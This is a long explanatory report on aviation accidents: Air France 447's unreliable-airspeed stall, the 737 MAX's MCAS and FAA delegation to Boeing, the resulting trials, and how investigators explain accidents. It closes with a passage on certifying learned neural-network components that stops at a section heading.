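Simulator studies support the idea that surprise causes much of the trouble pilots have in emergencies. In *The Effectiveness of Airline Pilot Training for Abnormal Events* (2013), Stephen Casner and colleagues gave 18 Boeing 747 pilots emergencies such as stalls and engine failures. The pilots responded correctly and similarly when an emergency came in the form used in training, but their responses were less appropriate and varied widely when it came in an unfamiliar form. Annemarie Landman and colleagues (2017) had 20 airline pilots recover from expected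 and unexpected stalls, and the pilots strayed further from the recovery steps when the stall was a surprise. Both groups were small, and the studies may understate the effect in flight because pilots in a simulator know they are not in danger.

### Which skills fade

In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Casner and colleagues tested 16 Boeing 747 pilots in a simulator and varied how much automation they could use. The pilots' instrument scanning and manual control were mostly intact, even among those who said they seldom practised. They had more trouble with the mental tasks that automation normally handles: keeping track of their position without a map display, deciding what to do next along the route, and recognising a failed instrument.

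Andreas Haslbeck and Hans-Juergen Hoermann found a clearer loss of manual precision in *Flying the Needles* (2016). They had 126 randomly selected airline pilots fly a landing approach by hand without a flight director and measured how far each strayed from the ideal path. Long-haul pilots, who land much less often, flew less accurately than short-haul pilots. Recent practice mattered more than the time since flight school. In 2010, Matthew Ebbatson and colleagues had also linked pilots' recent hand-flying experience to how well they controlled their speed in a demanding simulator exercise.

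These results can all be true. Haslbeck and Hoermann measured precision on one difficult task in a large group, while Casner and colleagues graded a small group on a wider range of tasks. A pilot may track a glide path less closely than before and still fly safely. Some of the gap between long-haul and short-haul pilots may also have causes other than practice, since the two groups differ in age, aircraft and career.

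On Air France 447, precise handling was a problem for the first few seconds, when the flying pilot rolled the aircraft from side to side. But holding a steady nose attitude doesn't take fine control. The crew needed the thinking skills to know that the margin between the normal angle of attack and the stall warning is only about 1.5 degrees at cruise height and speed, and to recognise that no airliner can climb there at 7,000 feet a minute for long without losing speed.

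Pilots had hardly learned to fly by hand at high altitude in the first place, and BEA named the lack of such training among the factors behind the accident. The training manual treated practice in recovering from unusual attitudes as unnecessary because the aircraft had protections, although the protections can disappear. An internal Air France review had already found that some long-haul pilots had poor handling skills and that general aeronautical knowledge was declining. Critics call this problem automation dependency, meaning that pilots rely on automatic systems so heavily that they struggle or hesitate to fly without them.

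### Comparing the remedies

Airlines can let pilots fly by hand more often, and in January 2013 the FAA urged them to encourage this when conditions are suitable. Hand flying is cheap and keeps manual precision up, but it takes some of the crew's attention away from traffic and radio calls, so it suits quiet airports in good weather. It would have helped little on Air France 447, because crews normally have to use the autopilot to hold altitude between 29,000 and 41,000 feet, where aircraft fly only 1,000 feet apart vertically. Practice at that height has to take place in a simulator. It is also hard to tell whether a policy works. In 2016 the inspector general of the US Transportation Department found that the FAA was poorly placed to know how often airline pilots flew by hand.

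Unreliable-airspeed drills train pilots for the failure that occurred on Air France 447. Above 10,000 feet, the Airbus procedure has the pilot switch off the automatic systems, set the nose 5 degrees up and select climb thrust, then look up more exact values in a table. Both copilots had practised this in a simulator within the previous six months. But the exercise took place at low altitude, with no fault messages and little surprise, and they did not connect it with the many alarms they faced at 35,000 feet. Drills need to resemble the real event so that pilots recognise when to use the procedure.

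Upset training covers stalls and extreme attitudes, whatever the cause. Since 2019 the FAA has required US airline pilots to practise recovering from full stalls and flying by hand with unreliable airspeed readings. When Air France 447 crashed, simulators could not reproduce full stalls well, because their data ended at the edge of the known flight envelope. A simulator that behaves wrongly in a stall can teach pilots the wrong response. Even with better simulators, pilots who know what is coming learn less than the exercise suggests. Landman and colleagues (2018) trained two groups of ten pilots in the same handling skills, one with varied, unpredictable scenarios and the other with predictable ones. The first group did better in a later test with an unexpected problem. Making scenarios unpredictable costs almost nothing, so airlines have little reason not to do it.

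An angle-of-attack display would show directly how close the wing is to a stall, without relying on speed. BEA thought it could help pilots make sense of the stall warning, and recommended that regulators consider requiring one. But the display would depend on angle-of-attack sensors, which failed at Perpignan and on the 737 MAX. On Air France 447, a display using the same 60-knot rule as the warning would have shown the angle rising during the climb, when recovery was easy, but would have gone blank in the deep stall.

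Designers can also change the handover. The A330's autopilot disconnected within about a second of the first false speeds. It could instead have been designed to hold the last good attitude and thrust for two minutes, display a message that the speeds were unreliable, and then hand control to the crew. Most blockages last one or two minutes, so many would clear before the pilots had to take over. In the longest of the 13 earlier cases, which lasted three minutes and 20 seconds, the crew would have had to take over but would at least have known what was wrong.

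A gradual handover has to hold pitch and thrust and ignore the speed readings. On 6 February 1996 the autopilot of a Birgenair Boeing 757 climbing out of Puerto Plata relied on a blocked probe that showed the aircraft flying too fast. It raised the nose while the automatic thrust reduced power, and the aircraft stalled and crashed into the sea. Agreement between sensors does not make them reliable either. In two of the 13 earlier cases, crews re-engaged the autopilot when two speeds agreed but both were wrong. A fixed attitude is safe only for a limited time, and not near the ground or in severe turbulence. Within those limits, a slower handover seems the strongest of these remedies, because pilots do not have to react well in the first seconds. The easiest to provide is the message itself, since the computers already had the information.

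### If automation has made flying safer

People often object that accidents such as this one get too much attention. In Airbus's published figures, jets with envelope protection have had fewer fatal accidents per flight than the previous generation. Some of the improvement has other causes, such as better terrain warnings, more reliable engines and the kinds of airline that buy new aircraft, but few people in aviation would argue for going back to jets without envelope protection.

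The objection is right about the total number of accidents. Critics sometimes cite the growing share of accidents that involve confused crews and failing automation, but this is weaker evidence than it seems, because that share can grow while the total falls. Suppose hand-flown airliners had ten fatal accidents in ten million flights. If automation prevented nine of them and added one failed handover, the total would fall to two, and half of those would be failed handovers.

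The defenders of automation are wrong only if they conclude that training for its failure matters less. If a handover like this one occurred once in 100,000 flying hours and a pilot flew 24,000 hours in a career, about 79 percent of pilots would retire without experiencing one. If engineers made the automation ten times more reliable, about 98 percent would. Fewer aircraft would crash, but almost every pilot who faced a handover would be doing so for the first time.

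## Certifying the aircraft and overseeing its maker: the FAA and Boeing

The FAA let Boeing leave MCAS out of the 737 MAX manual, so pilots did not know to train for it. The officials who agreed did not know that Boeing had just made MCAS much more powerful.

### Certificates and delegation

An airliner needs several approvals. A type certificate confirms that a design meets the safety rules. A production certificate confirms that the maker can build that design reliably. An airworthiness certificate confirms that an individual aircraft matches the approved design and is safe to fly. A maker that changes an existing model can apply for an amended type certificate. Significant changes must normally meet current rules, but the rest of the aircraft can follow older ones.

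The MAX was the twelfth derivative of an aircraft that the FAA certified in 1967. Derivatives keep parts with a long service record and let pilots move between versions with little training, but they can also preserve old weaknesses. Since 1982, newly certified airliners have commonly had a central alerting system that displays faults and helps pilots decide which to deal with first. Boeing argued that adding one to the MAX would be impractical and expensive, and the FAA granted an exception.

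An expert committee reporting to the US transportation secretary concluded in January 2020 that certifying the MAX as a new type would not have made it safer. That is plausible for MCAS, since the same people would probably have rated its hazards the same way, but less convincing for the alerts, because a new type would normally have needed the modern alerting system.

The FAA doesn't check every part of a design itself. Under a programme called Organization Designation Authorization, a group of Boeing employees, paid by the company, represents the FAA in approving tests, analyses and finished aircraft.

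The main argument for delegation is that the FAA cannot match the maker's expertise. View from the Wing's *FAA Gives Boeing Back The Power To Declare New 737 MAX* (2026), a post on a travel blog, puts the FAA's certification engineers at about 400 and Boeing's engineers at 40,000 or more, so each FAA engineer would have to check the work of about 100 people even if they did nothing else. Delegating routine checks also gives FAA engineers more time for unusual ones. AVweb's *Review Panel* quotes the international panel that reviewed the MAX's certification, which wrote that delegation "does not in itself compromise safety" if the FAA stays adequately involved.

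One argument against delegation is that delegates may have to choose between their employer and the regulator. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39 percent of the delegates who answered reported "undue pressure", and 29 percent worried about the consequences of reporting it. Another is that if the FAA delegates an item because the maker rates its hazard as low, a mistake in the rating also removes the outside check that might have caught it.

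### What the FAA knew about MCAS

The table draws on a report by the Democratic majority staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure. The staff relied heavily on Boeing's emails and documents, so their chronology is better supported than their judgements about motive.

| Date | At Boeing | At the FAA |
|---|---|---|
| November 2012 | A test pilot takes more than ten seconds to respond to unwanted MCAS movement in a simulator. | Boeing has no record of passing this on, and says the rules did not require it. |
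| June 2013 | Staff decide to describe MCAS as an addition to an older function, Speed Trim, to avoid "a greater certification and training impact". A delegate agrees. | The committee found no evidence that the delegate told the FAA. |
| 30 March 2016 | Managers approve the stronger MCAS. | Hours later, the FAA lets Boeing remove MCAS from the manual. |
| June 2016 | A delegate raises concerns about repeated activation and false sensor readings. | The delegate does not tell the FAA. |
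| August 2017 | Boeing finds that the sensor-disagreement alert does not work on most MAX aircraft. A delegate accepts a delay in repairing it. | The FAA learns of this only after the Lion Air crash. |
| December 2018 | Boeing tells the FAA that it did not redo its failure analyses after strengthening MCAS. | The FAA finds no breach of its rules. |

The redesign escaped review partly because different FAA groups handled flight tests, system safety and pilot training. The Transportation Department's inspector general reported in June 2020 that the flight-test staff knew about the stronger MCAS, but key certification engineers and the people who set pilot training did not. The international panel also blamed scattered information, and said that MCAS used the stabilizer in a way the rules had not foreseen. According to FlightGlobal, the panel said this should have led to an issue paper, in which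 the FAA formally sets out a question raised by a novel design. Presenting MCAS as part of Speed Trim made it look less novel.

Boeing argued that the manual could leave out MCAS because pilots would rarely encounter it and already knew the procedure for a runaway stabilizer. This was reasonable for the original version of MCAS but not for the stronger one, which Boeing approved the same day it asked to remove MCAS from the manual. The committee's staff could not establish whether Boeing had coordinated the approval and the request. In January 2019, after the Lion Air crash, Boeing still told the FAA that its reasoning was valid.

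### Simulator training

Boeing had promised airlines that pilots of the previous 737 could switch to the MAX without simulator training. In December 2011 it agreed to cut Southwest Airlines' price by at least $1 million per aircraft if the FAA required such training. Southwest had 200 firm orders and options on 191 more, so a simulator requirement could have cost Boeing between $200 million and $391 million on this contract.

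Boeing's aim of sparing 737 MAX pilots from retraining was legitimate, since airlines value aircraft that handle alike and retraining is expensive. But it gave Boeing's staff a reason to play down anything new. In 2013 managers rejected an engineer's request for synthetic airspeed, a calculated speed that can expose a false reading, because of its cost and because it might trigger simulator training. In 2014 Boeing announced that pilots would need no simulator course, two years before the FAA decided the matter.

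The FAA provisionally approved computer-based training in August 2016 and estimated it would take about two hours, though Boeing had allowed for up to 16. When a colleague brought up simulator training in March 2017, the 737's chief technical pilot replied, "Boeing will not allow that to happen." He later persuaded at least one foreign airline not to use a simulator. After the Lion Air crash, Boeing proposed that pilots learn about MCAS from printed material alone. On 1 March 2019, nine days before the Ethiopian crash, the FAA warned that this might not be enough.

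### Fifteen more crashes

The FAA's first draft of its emergency directive after the Lion Air crash mentioned MCAS, but the agency deleted the reference. Boeing described the system to airlines on 10 November 2018, after some had asked about it. In December the FAA estimated that, without a fix, the MAX could have 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet, killing more than 2,900 people.

The FAA could accept this number and still let the aircraft fly because the risk over a few months was much lower than the risk over the fleet's lifetime. For illustration, a fleet of 4,800 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year for 30 years, would fly 432 million hours, and 15 crashes would mean one in about 29 million hours. That is about 35 times the limit for a catastrophic failure condition, so Boeing had to change MCAS. But 300 aircraft would fly only about 330,000 hours in the 19 weeks between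 the two crashes, and at that rate the chance of a crash would be about 1 in 90. The FAA kept the MAX flying while Boeing worked on new software, and said it lacked the data to justify grounding the aircraft.

The estimate should have looked doubtful. If the MAX had flown 400,000 hours before the Lion Air crash (again a round figure), a rate of one crash in 29 million hours would have meant about a 1-in-70 chance of a crash that early. So either Lion Air was very unlucky or the true rate was much higher. The FAA could reasonably hope that its directive had reduced the risk, but any reduction depended on pilots recognising the malfunction among many alerts. When the FAA's head of aviation safety spoke to the committee's staff in December 2019, he was not familiar with the details of the estimate.

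China, the EU and Canada grounded the MAX before the FAA did so on 13 March 2019.

### Regulatory capture and its rivals

The committee's staff attributed the FAA's weak oversight to regulatory capture, in which an agency that should protect the public comes to serve the industry it regulates. Capture does not require bribery, since officials may come to share the industry's outlook. In *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014), Daniel Carpenter and David Moss set a demanding test for capture, which requires an accuser to show that the industry tried to move policy away from the public interest and towards its own, and succeeded.

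| Explanation | Evidence for it | What it leaves unexplained |
|---|---|---|
| Too few staff and too little expertise | The international panel found too few FAA specialists on the MAX, with too little awareness of MCAS | Managers who overruled the specialists they had |
| Fragmented information | Flight-test staff knew about the redesign, but training staff did not | Decisions after the Lion Air crash |
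| Concealment by Boeing | Boeing admitted in 2021 that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA group that sets training | Decisions after Boeing had described MCAS |
| Capture | FAA managers sided with Boeing against their own specialists over lightning protection on the 787 | The FAA's resistance over training in March 2019 |

Insurance Journal (2019) reported the panel's findings on staffing, along with evidence of pressure on Boeing's delegates. A 2020 draft survey of FAA safety staff also supports the capture explanation. Of the respondents, 49 percent believed the agency would not address safety concerns, and 43 percent thought it delegated too much.

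For the original approval of MCAS, concealment and fragmented information explain more than capture does. Nobody has shown that an FAA official understood the danger and approved the system anyway to help Boeing. The FAA's low estimate of the short-term risk can explain why it kept the aircraft flying after the first crash, but concealment cannot. The 787 dispute comes closer to meeting Carpenter and Moss's test, because the FAA's specialists did object and their managers overruled them. Capture may still have contributed to the MCAS failure by making the FAA comfortable with delegating so much.

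Boeing and the FAA have both suggested that the MAX's certification followed the rules. The committee's staff reasonably answered that rules that allow two such crashes need repair. About 200 aircraft also did not comply, because Boeing had delivered them without a working sensor-disagreement alert. The FAA's acting head wrote in July 2019 that the alert had to work on every MAX because it was part of the approved design.

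In February 2021 the inspector general found the FAA's process inadequate for judging new systems on older aircraft models, according to The Columbian. Boeing replied that it had cooperated with the review and had already made "meaningful improvements".

### The 2020 law

Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in December 2020. Makers must now tell the FAA about any system that can change an airliner's flight path without a pilot's command, and explain how it can fail. This rule would have covered MCAS regardless of how Boeing had rated it. Before the FAA delegates approval of a critical design feature, it must check the assumptions about pilots that the feature relies on. The FAA also approves the individuals who do delegated work, and the law bars makers from interfering with that work.

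The law also set a deadline of December 2022, after which a new airliner would need a modern alerting system to get its certificate. The MAX 7 and MAX 10 missed the deadline, and Congress exempted them on condition that Boeing improve the MAX's angle-of-attack data and give pilots a way to silence false stall warnings.

### The criminal case

In January 2021 the Justice Department charged Boeing with conspiring to defraud the FAA but agreed to defer prosecution for three years in return for payments and better compliance. Mark Forkner, the former chief technical pilot, was the only person to stand trial, and a jury acquitted him in March 2022. In October 2022 the judge in the Boeing case, Reed O'Connor, ruled that prosecutors had violated the crash victims' rights by not consulting their families about the agreement.

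On 5 January 2024, two days before the agreement was due to expire, a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines MAX 9 in flight. That May, prosecutors decided that Boeing had breached its obligations. Boeing agreed to plead guilty, but O'Connor rejected the plea deal. In May 2025 the department offered to drop the charge under a new deal. Newsmax's *Appeals Court Upholds Dismissal of Boeing Criminal Case* (2026) lists its terms as $444.5 million for the victims' families, a $243.6 million fine and $455 million for safety and compliance. O'Connor thought the deal failed to secure accountability, but he dismissed the case that November because he believed he had no authority to refuse.

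Dozens of families appealed the dismissal, which ended the criminal case before any jury heard the evidence against Boeing. Boeing's lawyer said more than 60 other families supported the deal (WTOP News, *US appeals court denies bid from families of Boeing 737 Max crash*, 2026). The appeals court rejected the challenge on 31 March 2026. The families' lawyer, Paul Cassell, complains in *A Fifth Circuit Bait-and-Switch to Ignore Crime Victims' Rights* (The Volokh Conspiracy, 2026) that the same court had called their challenge premature in 2023 and now called it too late. In May the court refused to rehear the case, saying it had no jurisdiction to review the dismissal (Curley, *5th Circ. Won't Rehear DOJ's Dropped Boeing Criminal Case*, 2026).

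### Delegation since the crashes

The FAA stopped letting Boeing sign airworthiness certificates for new MAX aircraft in 2019 and for the 787 in 2022. It tried to return this task to Boeing in August 2023. According to View from the Wing, the inspector general found that the FAA had no objective criteria for doing so, that problems in 737 inspections were increasing, and that the FAA had based its 787 decision on three inspections. The Alaska Airlines accident then halted the plan.

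From September 2025, Boeing and the FAA issued certificates in alternate weeks. The FAA (2026) announced that both had found comparable production quality over eight months, and it returned the whole task to Boeing from 20 July 2026. This comparison is much better evidence than three inspections, but it only concerns how well Boeing builds aircraft. MCAS, which crashed two aircraft, was part of the approved design, so a perfect factory inspection would have passed it.

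Disagreements inside the FAA are still hard to resolve. In 2023 an engine safety device on the MAX released smoke into the aircraft after each of two bird strikes. One FAA team wanted to change takeoff procedures until a permanent fix was ready, but the review board with the final say rejected the change because it might add to pilots' workload. The Spokesman-Review's *Government watchdog urges FAA to address Boeing Max engine issue* reports that in April 2026 the inspector general found the board had not addressed all of the FAA accident investigators' concerns. He also found that the FAA had followed its policy overall. The agency accepted his recommendations and defended the board as effective.

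### Questions about an approval's independence

1. **Who decided that the item was routine?** If the maker's hazard rating led the regulator to delegate it, someone outside the company should check the rating first.
2. **Which version did each official approve?** Put the date of every signature beside the date of the latest design change. For the MAX manual, this would have shown a redesign and a deletion on the same day.
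3. **What did the regulator test or calculate itself?** If it only read the maker's summary, ask for the raw results, including the worst one.
4. **What does a "no" cost?** Look for contracts, bonuses and launch dates that depend on the answer. Then ask how often delegates have refused approval, and what happened to them afterwards.
5. **Can a delegate reach the regulator without going through a manager?** Ask to see a recent example.
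6. **Who overruled the specialists?** A manager who does so should give a technical reason in writing, and the specialists should be able to appeal to someone outside that chain of command.
7. **What would make the regulator withdraw the approval?** It should name the evidence in advance, before an accident creates pressure to wait for more data.

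## Explaining an accident: pilot error, design and myths

People rarely fix problems that their explanation of an accident leaves out. After the 737 MAX crashes, Congress tightened the FAA's process for certifying aircraft, largely because investigators had traced the crashes to decisions at Boeing and the FAA. If the investigators had blamed only the pilots, the obvious remedy would have been more training.

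### Three kinds of explanation

Herbert Heinrich, an American insurance engineer whose safety textbook first came out in 1931, compared an accident to a row of falling dominoes, in which removing one prevents the injury. Investigators who use this model collect recorder data, broken parts and witness statements and put them in chronological order. That is the best way to establish what happened. But investigators also have to choose where the chain of events begins, and they tend to stop at the last person who acted or at a cause they know how to fix.

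The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some systems will have accidents however well people run them. In these systems, parts affect each other in ways nobody planned (interactive complexity), and trouble spreads faster than anyone can stop it (tight coupling). Extra safety devices can increase the risk because they add more parts that interact. An investigator who follows Perrow maps the connections between parts and works out how much time people had to intervene.

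Perrow's main example was the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. In *Was Three Mile Island a "Normal Accident"?* (2001), Andrew Hopkins argued that ordinary management failures explain it well enough. There is also no agreed way to measure complexity or coupling, so Perrow's theory is better at explaining how trouble spreads than at showing that an accident was unavoidable.

Leveson's *Engineering a Safer World* (2011) treats an accident as a loss of control across a whole system. Regulators constrain manufacturers, managers constrain engineers, and pilots control the aircraft. Each, like an autobrake's computer, acts on a process model that may be wrong. The investigator asks what each was responsible for, what they knew, and why their decisions seemed right. This takes much longer, and it can turn up so many contributors that it's hard to say which to deal with first.

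| Approach | What to collect on Air France 447 | What this brings out |
|---|---|---|
| Chain of events | Recorder data, stick movements, the order of the alarms | Ice, autopilot disconnection, nose-up inputs, stall |
| Normal accident | A map of every function that used the probes' data | One cause upset the speed and altitude readings, the flight director and the stall warning within about a minute |
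| Loss of control across the system | Incident reports, training records, inspection schedules, regulators' decisions | Europe's regulator had studied earlier icing cases and decided not to make new probes mandatory |

The BEA's 2012 report on the Air France Flight 447 crash lists six events, from the inconsistent speeds to the undiagnosed stall, and then the factors that explain them. It also examines the airline and its oversight. French authorities inspected Air France about 80 times a year for 350,000 flights, about a quarter as many inspections per flight as a small airline received. Air France had fitted a newer type of airspeed probe to the first of its aircraft on 30 May 2009, the day before Flight 447 took off.

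BEA also criticised the assumption behind the emergency procedures, which was that a crew would first steady the aircraft and then find the right checklist. A crew that is surprised badly enough can do neither, so both defences fail together, which BEA compared to a common-mode failure.

### From pilot error to design

In 1947 Paul Fitts and Richard Jones, psychologists working for the US Army Air Forces, published an analysis of 460 "pilot-error" experiences with cockpit controls. About half were substitution errors, in which a pilot operated the wrong control. Differences between cockpits made such mistakes more likely. For example, the throttle was the left-hand of three levers on the B-25 bomber but the middle one on the C-47 transport. A pilot who switched aircraft and grabbed the wrong lever had made an error, but standardising the layout could prevent it from happening again, while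 telling pilots to be careful would have changed little.

Sidney Dekker, a safety researcher and pilot, extended this argument in *The Field Guide to Understanding Human Error* (2006). He treats human error as the starting point of an investigation and warns against hindsight. Investigators know how the flight ended, so they can see which of a dozen signals mattered. In a 1975 study of this effect by the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff, people who learned how a historical conflict ended judged that outcome more likely, changed their minds about which facts were relevant, and didn't notice that the knowledge had influenced them. Dekker therefore asks investigators to avoid phrases such as "they should have noticed" and to reconstruct what the crew could see and was trying to do.

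In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argued that the human operator of an automated system may take the moral and legal blame for an accident, which protects the technology and its makers. A car's crumple zone similarly absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Air France 447 was one of her examples.

People who defend pilot error as an explanation usually argue that crews facing the same malfunction perform differently, and that the difference can decide who lives. The crew that flew the Lion Air aircraft the night before its crash had the same MCAS fault and landed safely. Thirteen other crews lost their speed readings in cruise, as Air France 447 did, and landed safely. Instructors also need to know what the pilots did wrong so they can train other crews to avoid it. An investigator can describe the mistake plainly and still explain it by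 design or training. BEA's report on Air France 447 lists "inappropriate control inputs" and, among the explanations, the lack of any high-altitude training in manual flying.

### Air France 447 in court

The criminal case took far longer than the inquiry. Investigating judges dropped it in August 2019, but in May 2021 a chamber of the Paris appeal court sent Airbus and Air France to trial on charges of involuntary manslaughter (Cour d'appel de Paris, 2026).

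The trial court acquitted Air France and Airbus over the Rio-Paris crash on 17 April 2023. According to Insurance Journal's *French Court Clears Air France, Airbus Over Rio-Paris Plane Crash* (2023), the judge found four acts of negligence by Airbus and one by Air France. For example, Airbus had not combined reports from different airlines to identify a wider pattern, and the cockpit display gave pilots less detail than the aircraft was sending to engineers on the ground. But the judge held that "a probable causal link isn't sufficient" for a conviction. Both companies remained liable for damages under civil law. The prosecutors had said at the trial that they could not establish guilt, but they appealed ten days after the verdict.

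On 21 May 2026 the appeal court convicted both companies and fined each the maximum, €225,000. In Cour d'appel de Paris' *Les fautes retenues* (2026), it lists the faults:

- Airbus did not add a cockpit message explaining the cause of the failure after the first incidents involving all three probes.
- Airbus had not introduced a new stall recovery procedure before the accident.
- Airbus kept the failure rated "major". A "hazardous" rating would have allowed regulators to ground the aircraft.
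- Airbus was slow to inform airlines of the risk.
- Air France's training did not prepare crews for this situation.
- Air France made too little use of its own crews' reports of similar incidents in 2008 and 2009.

The two courts agreed on much of the negligence but disagreed about whether it had caused the crash. French law lets a court convict a company for ordinary negligence that contributed only indirectly, but the contribution must be certain. The appeal judges held that the trial court should have looked at the faults together, as links in one causal chain. Boursorama's *Crash du Rio-Paris* reports that they relied on earlier rulings that a fault can justify a conviction without being the only cause. They also noted that Airbus knew of 20 cases of high-altitude icing by the day of the crash.

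The judgment is stronger on the cockpit messages, the training and the "major" rating than on the stall procedure. BEA had pointed to the same gaps in the messages and training, and found that the crew's behaviour did not match the assumptions behind the rating. Boeing also rated MCAS "major", based on similar assumptions about crews. On the stall procedure, experts told the court that the aircraft was still recoverable at 35,000 feet, but neither copilot ever identified the stall, and a crew has to recognise a stall before it can use the recovery procedure.

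The presiding judge, Sylvie Madec, said of the pilots that "nothing can be held against them", according to ETV Bharat's *Air France, Airbus Convicted Of Manslaughter In 2009 Paris-Rio Crash* (2026). The court did not rule out that they had made mistakes, but considered them too poorly prepared for such a complex failure. That is a defensible moral judgement, but it would be incomplete as a technical account because it leaves out the nose-up inputs that led to the stall. France's main pilots' union called the ruling an essential step, according to TourMaG's *Crash du vol AF447* (2026). The union had joined the case to argue that the crash could not be blamed on the pilots alone.

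Both companies announced appeals to the Court of Cassation, France's highest court for such cases, which rules on points of law and does not retry the facts. Airbus objects in *AF447 Flight* (2026) that the conviction contradicts the 2019 dismissal and the 2023 acquittal.

### Why an inquiry and a court ask different questions

A safety inquiry is meant to prevent future accidents, so investigators can act on a possible cause. BEA could therefore recommend changes to the flight director because its commands "may have" troubled the crew. Under European law, such a recommendation creates no presumption of blame. BEA made 41 recommendations to bodies including Europe's regulator, the FAA and ICAO, none of which was on trial.

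A criminal court decides whether a particular defendant committed a particular offence. It has to leave out causes that can't be attributed to a defendant, and it has to answer yes or no even when the evidence is mixed. It is also slow. The BEA finished its investigation in three years, and the conviction came after seventeen. If airlines had waited for the conviction before changing their training, pilots would have flown with the old training for more than a decade longer.

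But a trial can bring out things that an inquiry passes over. The 2022 trial drew attention to discussions that Airbus and Air France had about the probes before the accident. Families also want an official finding of who was at fault, which an inquiry may not give. The risk is that people stop admitting mistakes if their words may end up in court. The judgment against Air France rests partly on pilots' reports that the airline handled badly, and pilots might stop making such reports.

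### The dispute over Ethiopian 302

Safety investigators can disagree too. Under ICAO's rules, the country where an aircraft crashes normally leads the inquiry. The NTSB explains that other participating countries can comment on the draft report and, if the lead agency rejects their comments, ask the agency to append them.

The final report on Ethiopian Airlines 302, which Ethiopia's investigation bureau published in December 2022, focused on MCAS. The American NTSB and the French BEA had been asking for a better analysis of the crew's performance since January 2021, but according to AVweb's *French Investigators Join NTSB In Criticizing Ethiopian 737 Max Report*, the final version did not include the BEA's comments. The NTSB accepted that MCAS had pushed the nose down, but believed that a crew following the procedures of the time could have recovered. The BEA pointed to the engines, which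 stayed at takeoff thrust, and to the captain's limited use of electric trim. The NTSB also rejected the Ethiopian finding that an electrical fault had caused the false sensor reading, and thought a bird had most likely struck the sensor.

The Ethiopian and American sides each had an interest to protect, since the Ethiopian state owns the airline and Boeing is one of America's largest exporters. BEA's criticism carries more weight because France is home to Boeing's main competitor, so BEA had no obvious reason to shift blame away from Boeing.

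The Ethiopian bureau was wrong to leave out the crew's actions. Pilots of other aircraft may face a similar burst of false alarms, and they need to know how excessive speed affects a manual trim wheel. But Aviation Week's *Ethiopian-Led 737 MAX Probe Ignores Human Factors Issues* reports that some people involved in the investigation thought pilot performance played a greater role than the design. That is hard to accept when two of the three crews that faced the malfunction crashed. A different crew might have saved Flight 302, but the design should not have required exceptional pilots to recover from the malfunction.

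### Popular stories and the record

Some accidents are remembered mainly as one-line stories. Most of these stories contain a fact but mislead by leaving out other conditions that were necessary for the accident.

| Popular version | What the record adds | What a believer would miss |
|---|---|---|
| One bug caused the Therac-25 overdoses | Two different faults, at Tyler and at Yakima, and earlier overdoses that nobody fully explained | Repairing the Tyler fault would have left the Yakima one |
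| One number conversion destroyed Ariane 5 | The calculation had no use in flight, and both units followed a rule to shut down | A guard on that variable would have left two others unguarded |
| A mix-up of units lost Mars Climate Orbiter | NASA's board listed eight contributing causes, including an optional last course correction that the team did not make | Navigators would still have had doubts that nobody followed up |
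| NASA cleared Toyota's electronics | NASA wrote that finding no proof did not clear them | Its analysis relied partly on what Toyota had told it |
| A court proved that Toyota's code killed | A civil jury chose the more likely of two accounts | Pressing the wrong pedal explains many other cases |

NASA launched the Mariner 1 probe towards Venus on 22 July 1962, and a safety officer destroyed the rocket nearly five minutes later because it was off course. Within a week the New York Times ran a headline blaming a missing hyphen, which the writer Arthur C. Clarke later called the most expensive hyphen in history.

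In *Beyond the Limits* (1989), the historian Paul Ceruzzi describes the missing symbol as a bar over a letter in the handwritten guidance equations. The bar meant that the program should use a smoothed value of the rocket's speed. If the radar's readings came every half second and scattered by 3 metres a second either way (invented figures), two successive readings could differ by 6 metres a second, which would look like braking harder than the pull of gravity. Averaging ten readings would cut the typical scatter to about 1 metre a second. Without the bar, the program treated the scatter as real changes in speed and sent unnecessary corrections.

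The other error had an effect because a beacon on the rocket worked only intermittently, and the ground computer went wrong while handling the poor signal. The same equations had apparently done no harm on earlier flights, when the beacon worked. In software for NASA's Mercury flights, a programmer typed a full stop instead of a comma in a Fortran program, and staff caught the mistake in time. Some versions of the story wrongly blame that mistake for this accident.

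Even official sources can mislead here, because a NASA official told Congress about a "hyphen" soon after the loss. A reader who wants to check such a story can take these steps:

1. **Find the earliest technical document.** Look for the inquiry's own report, and check whether it is preliminary or final. Testimony and press summaries often simplify.
2. **Remove the supposed cause and replay the accident.** Then do the same for every other condition in the report. If removing any of several would have prevented the loss, the story has picked one.
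3. **Look for the same fault without the accident.** Earlier flights or similar machines may show what kept it harmless.
4. **Note what question the author had to answer.** A jury, a safety board and a manufacturer's lawyer can all be accurate and still reach different conclusions.
5. **Read the dissent.** Appended comments and rejected drafts show where the evidence was weak.
6. **Compare the story with the repairs.** Engineers who change five things after a one-cause accident probably found more than one cause.
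7. **Check the date.** Anyone who last read about Air France 447 in 2023 would believe that the courts had cleared both companies.

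## Applying the lessons to learned AI components

Investigators could explain Ariane 5, the Therac-25 and MCAS partly because people had written every rule those systems followed. They could point to Ariane 5's unguarded conversion or MCAS's reliance on a single sensor. A learned component has no such rule to find, because its behaviour comes from training on data. Its developers choose the examples and the training method but don't decide what it will do in each situation. Engineers use such components for tasks that nobody can reduce to written rules, such as spotting a sign in a camera image.

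### What training changes

Most learned components are neural networks. A network multiplies its inputs by stored numbers called weights, adds the results, and repeats this through several layers to produce an output. During training, a program adjusts the weights until the outputs match a large set of examples, usually ones with known answers.

Learned components undermine much of what DO-178C, the aviation software standard, relies on. Its tests compare software with written requirements, but nobody can list every way a no-entry sign may look in rain, glare or shadow. For a learned component, the requirement becomes a performance figure plus a collection of images, so any condition missing from the images is also missing from the requirement.

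Traceability also fails, because a single weight can affect the answer to almost any input. A reviewer can't point to the weights that detect signs in rain, or identify a part that serves no purpose, as a reviewer could have with Ariane 5's alignment function.

A reviewer learns very little from a neural network's structural coverage. The program that runs a network is mostly a loop of multiplications and additions, often with a step that turns negative numbers into zero. Processing one image puts thousands of positive and negative numbers through that step, so it will probably run every statement and take every branch. A tester could reach full coverage with one image and still know nothing about how the network handles other images.

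The training data also set the validated operating conditions. If no training image shows snow, snow is outside those conditions, even if no one has documented this. Ariane 5's number format had a known limit, whereas a network produces an answer for any image and may give no warning when the image is unfamiliar. Retraining can change every weight, so evidence for one version does not automatically apply to the next.

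### A trained network can be deterministic

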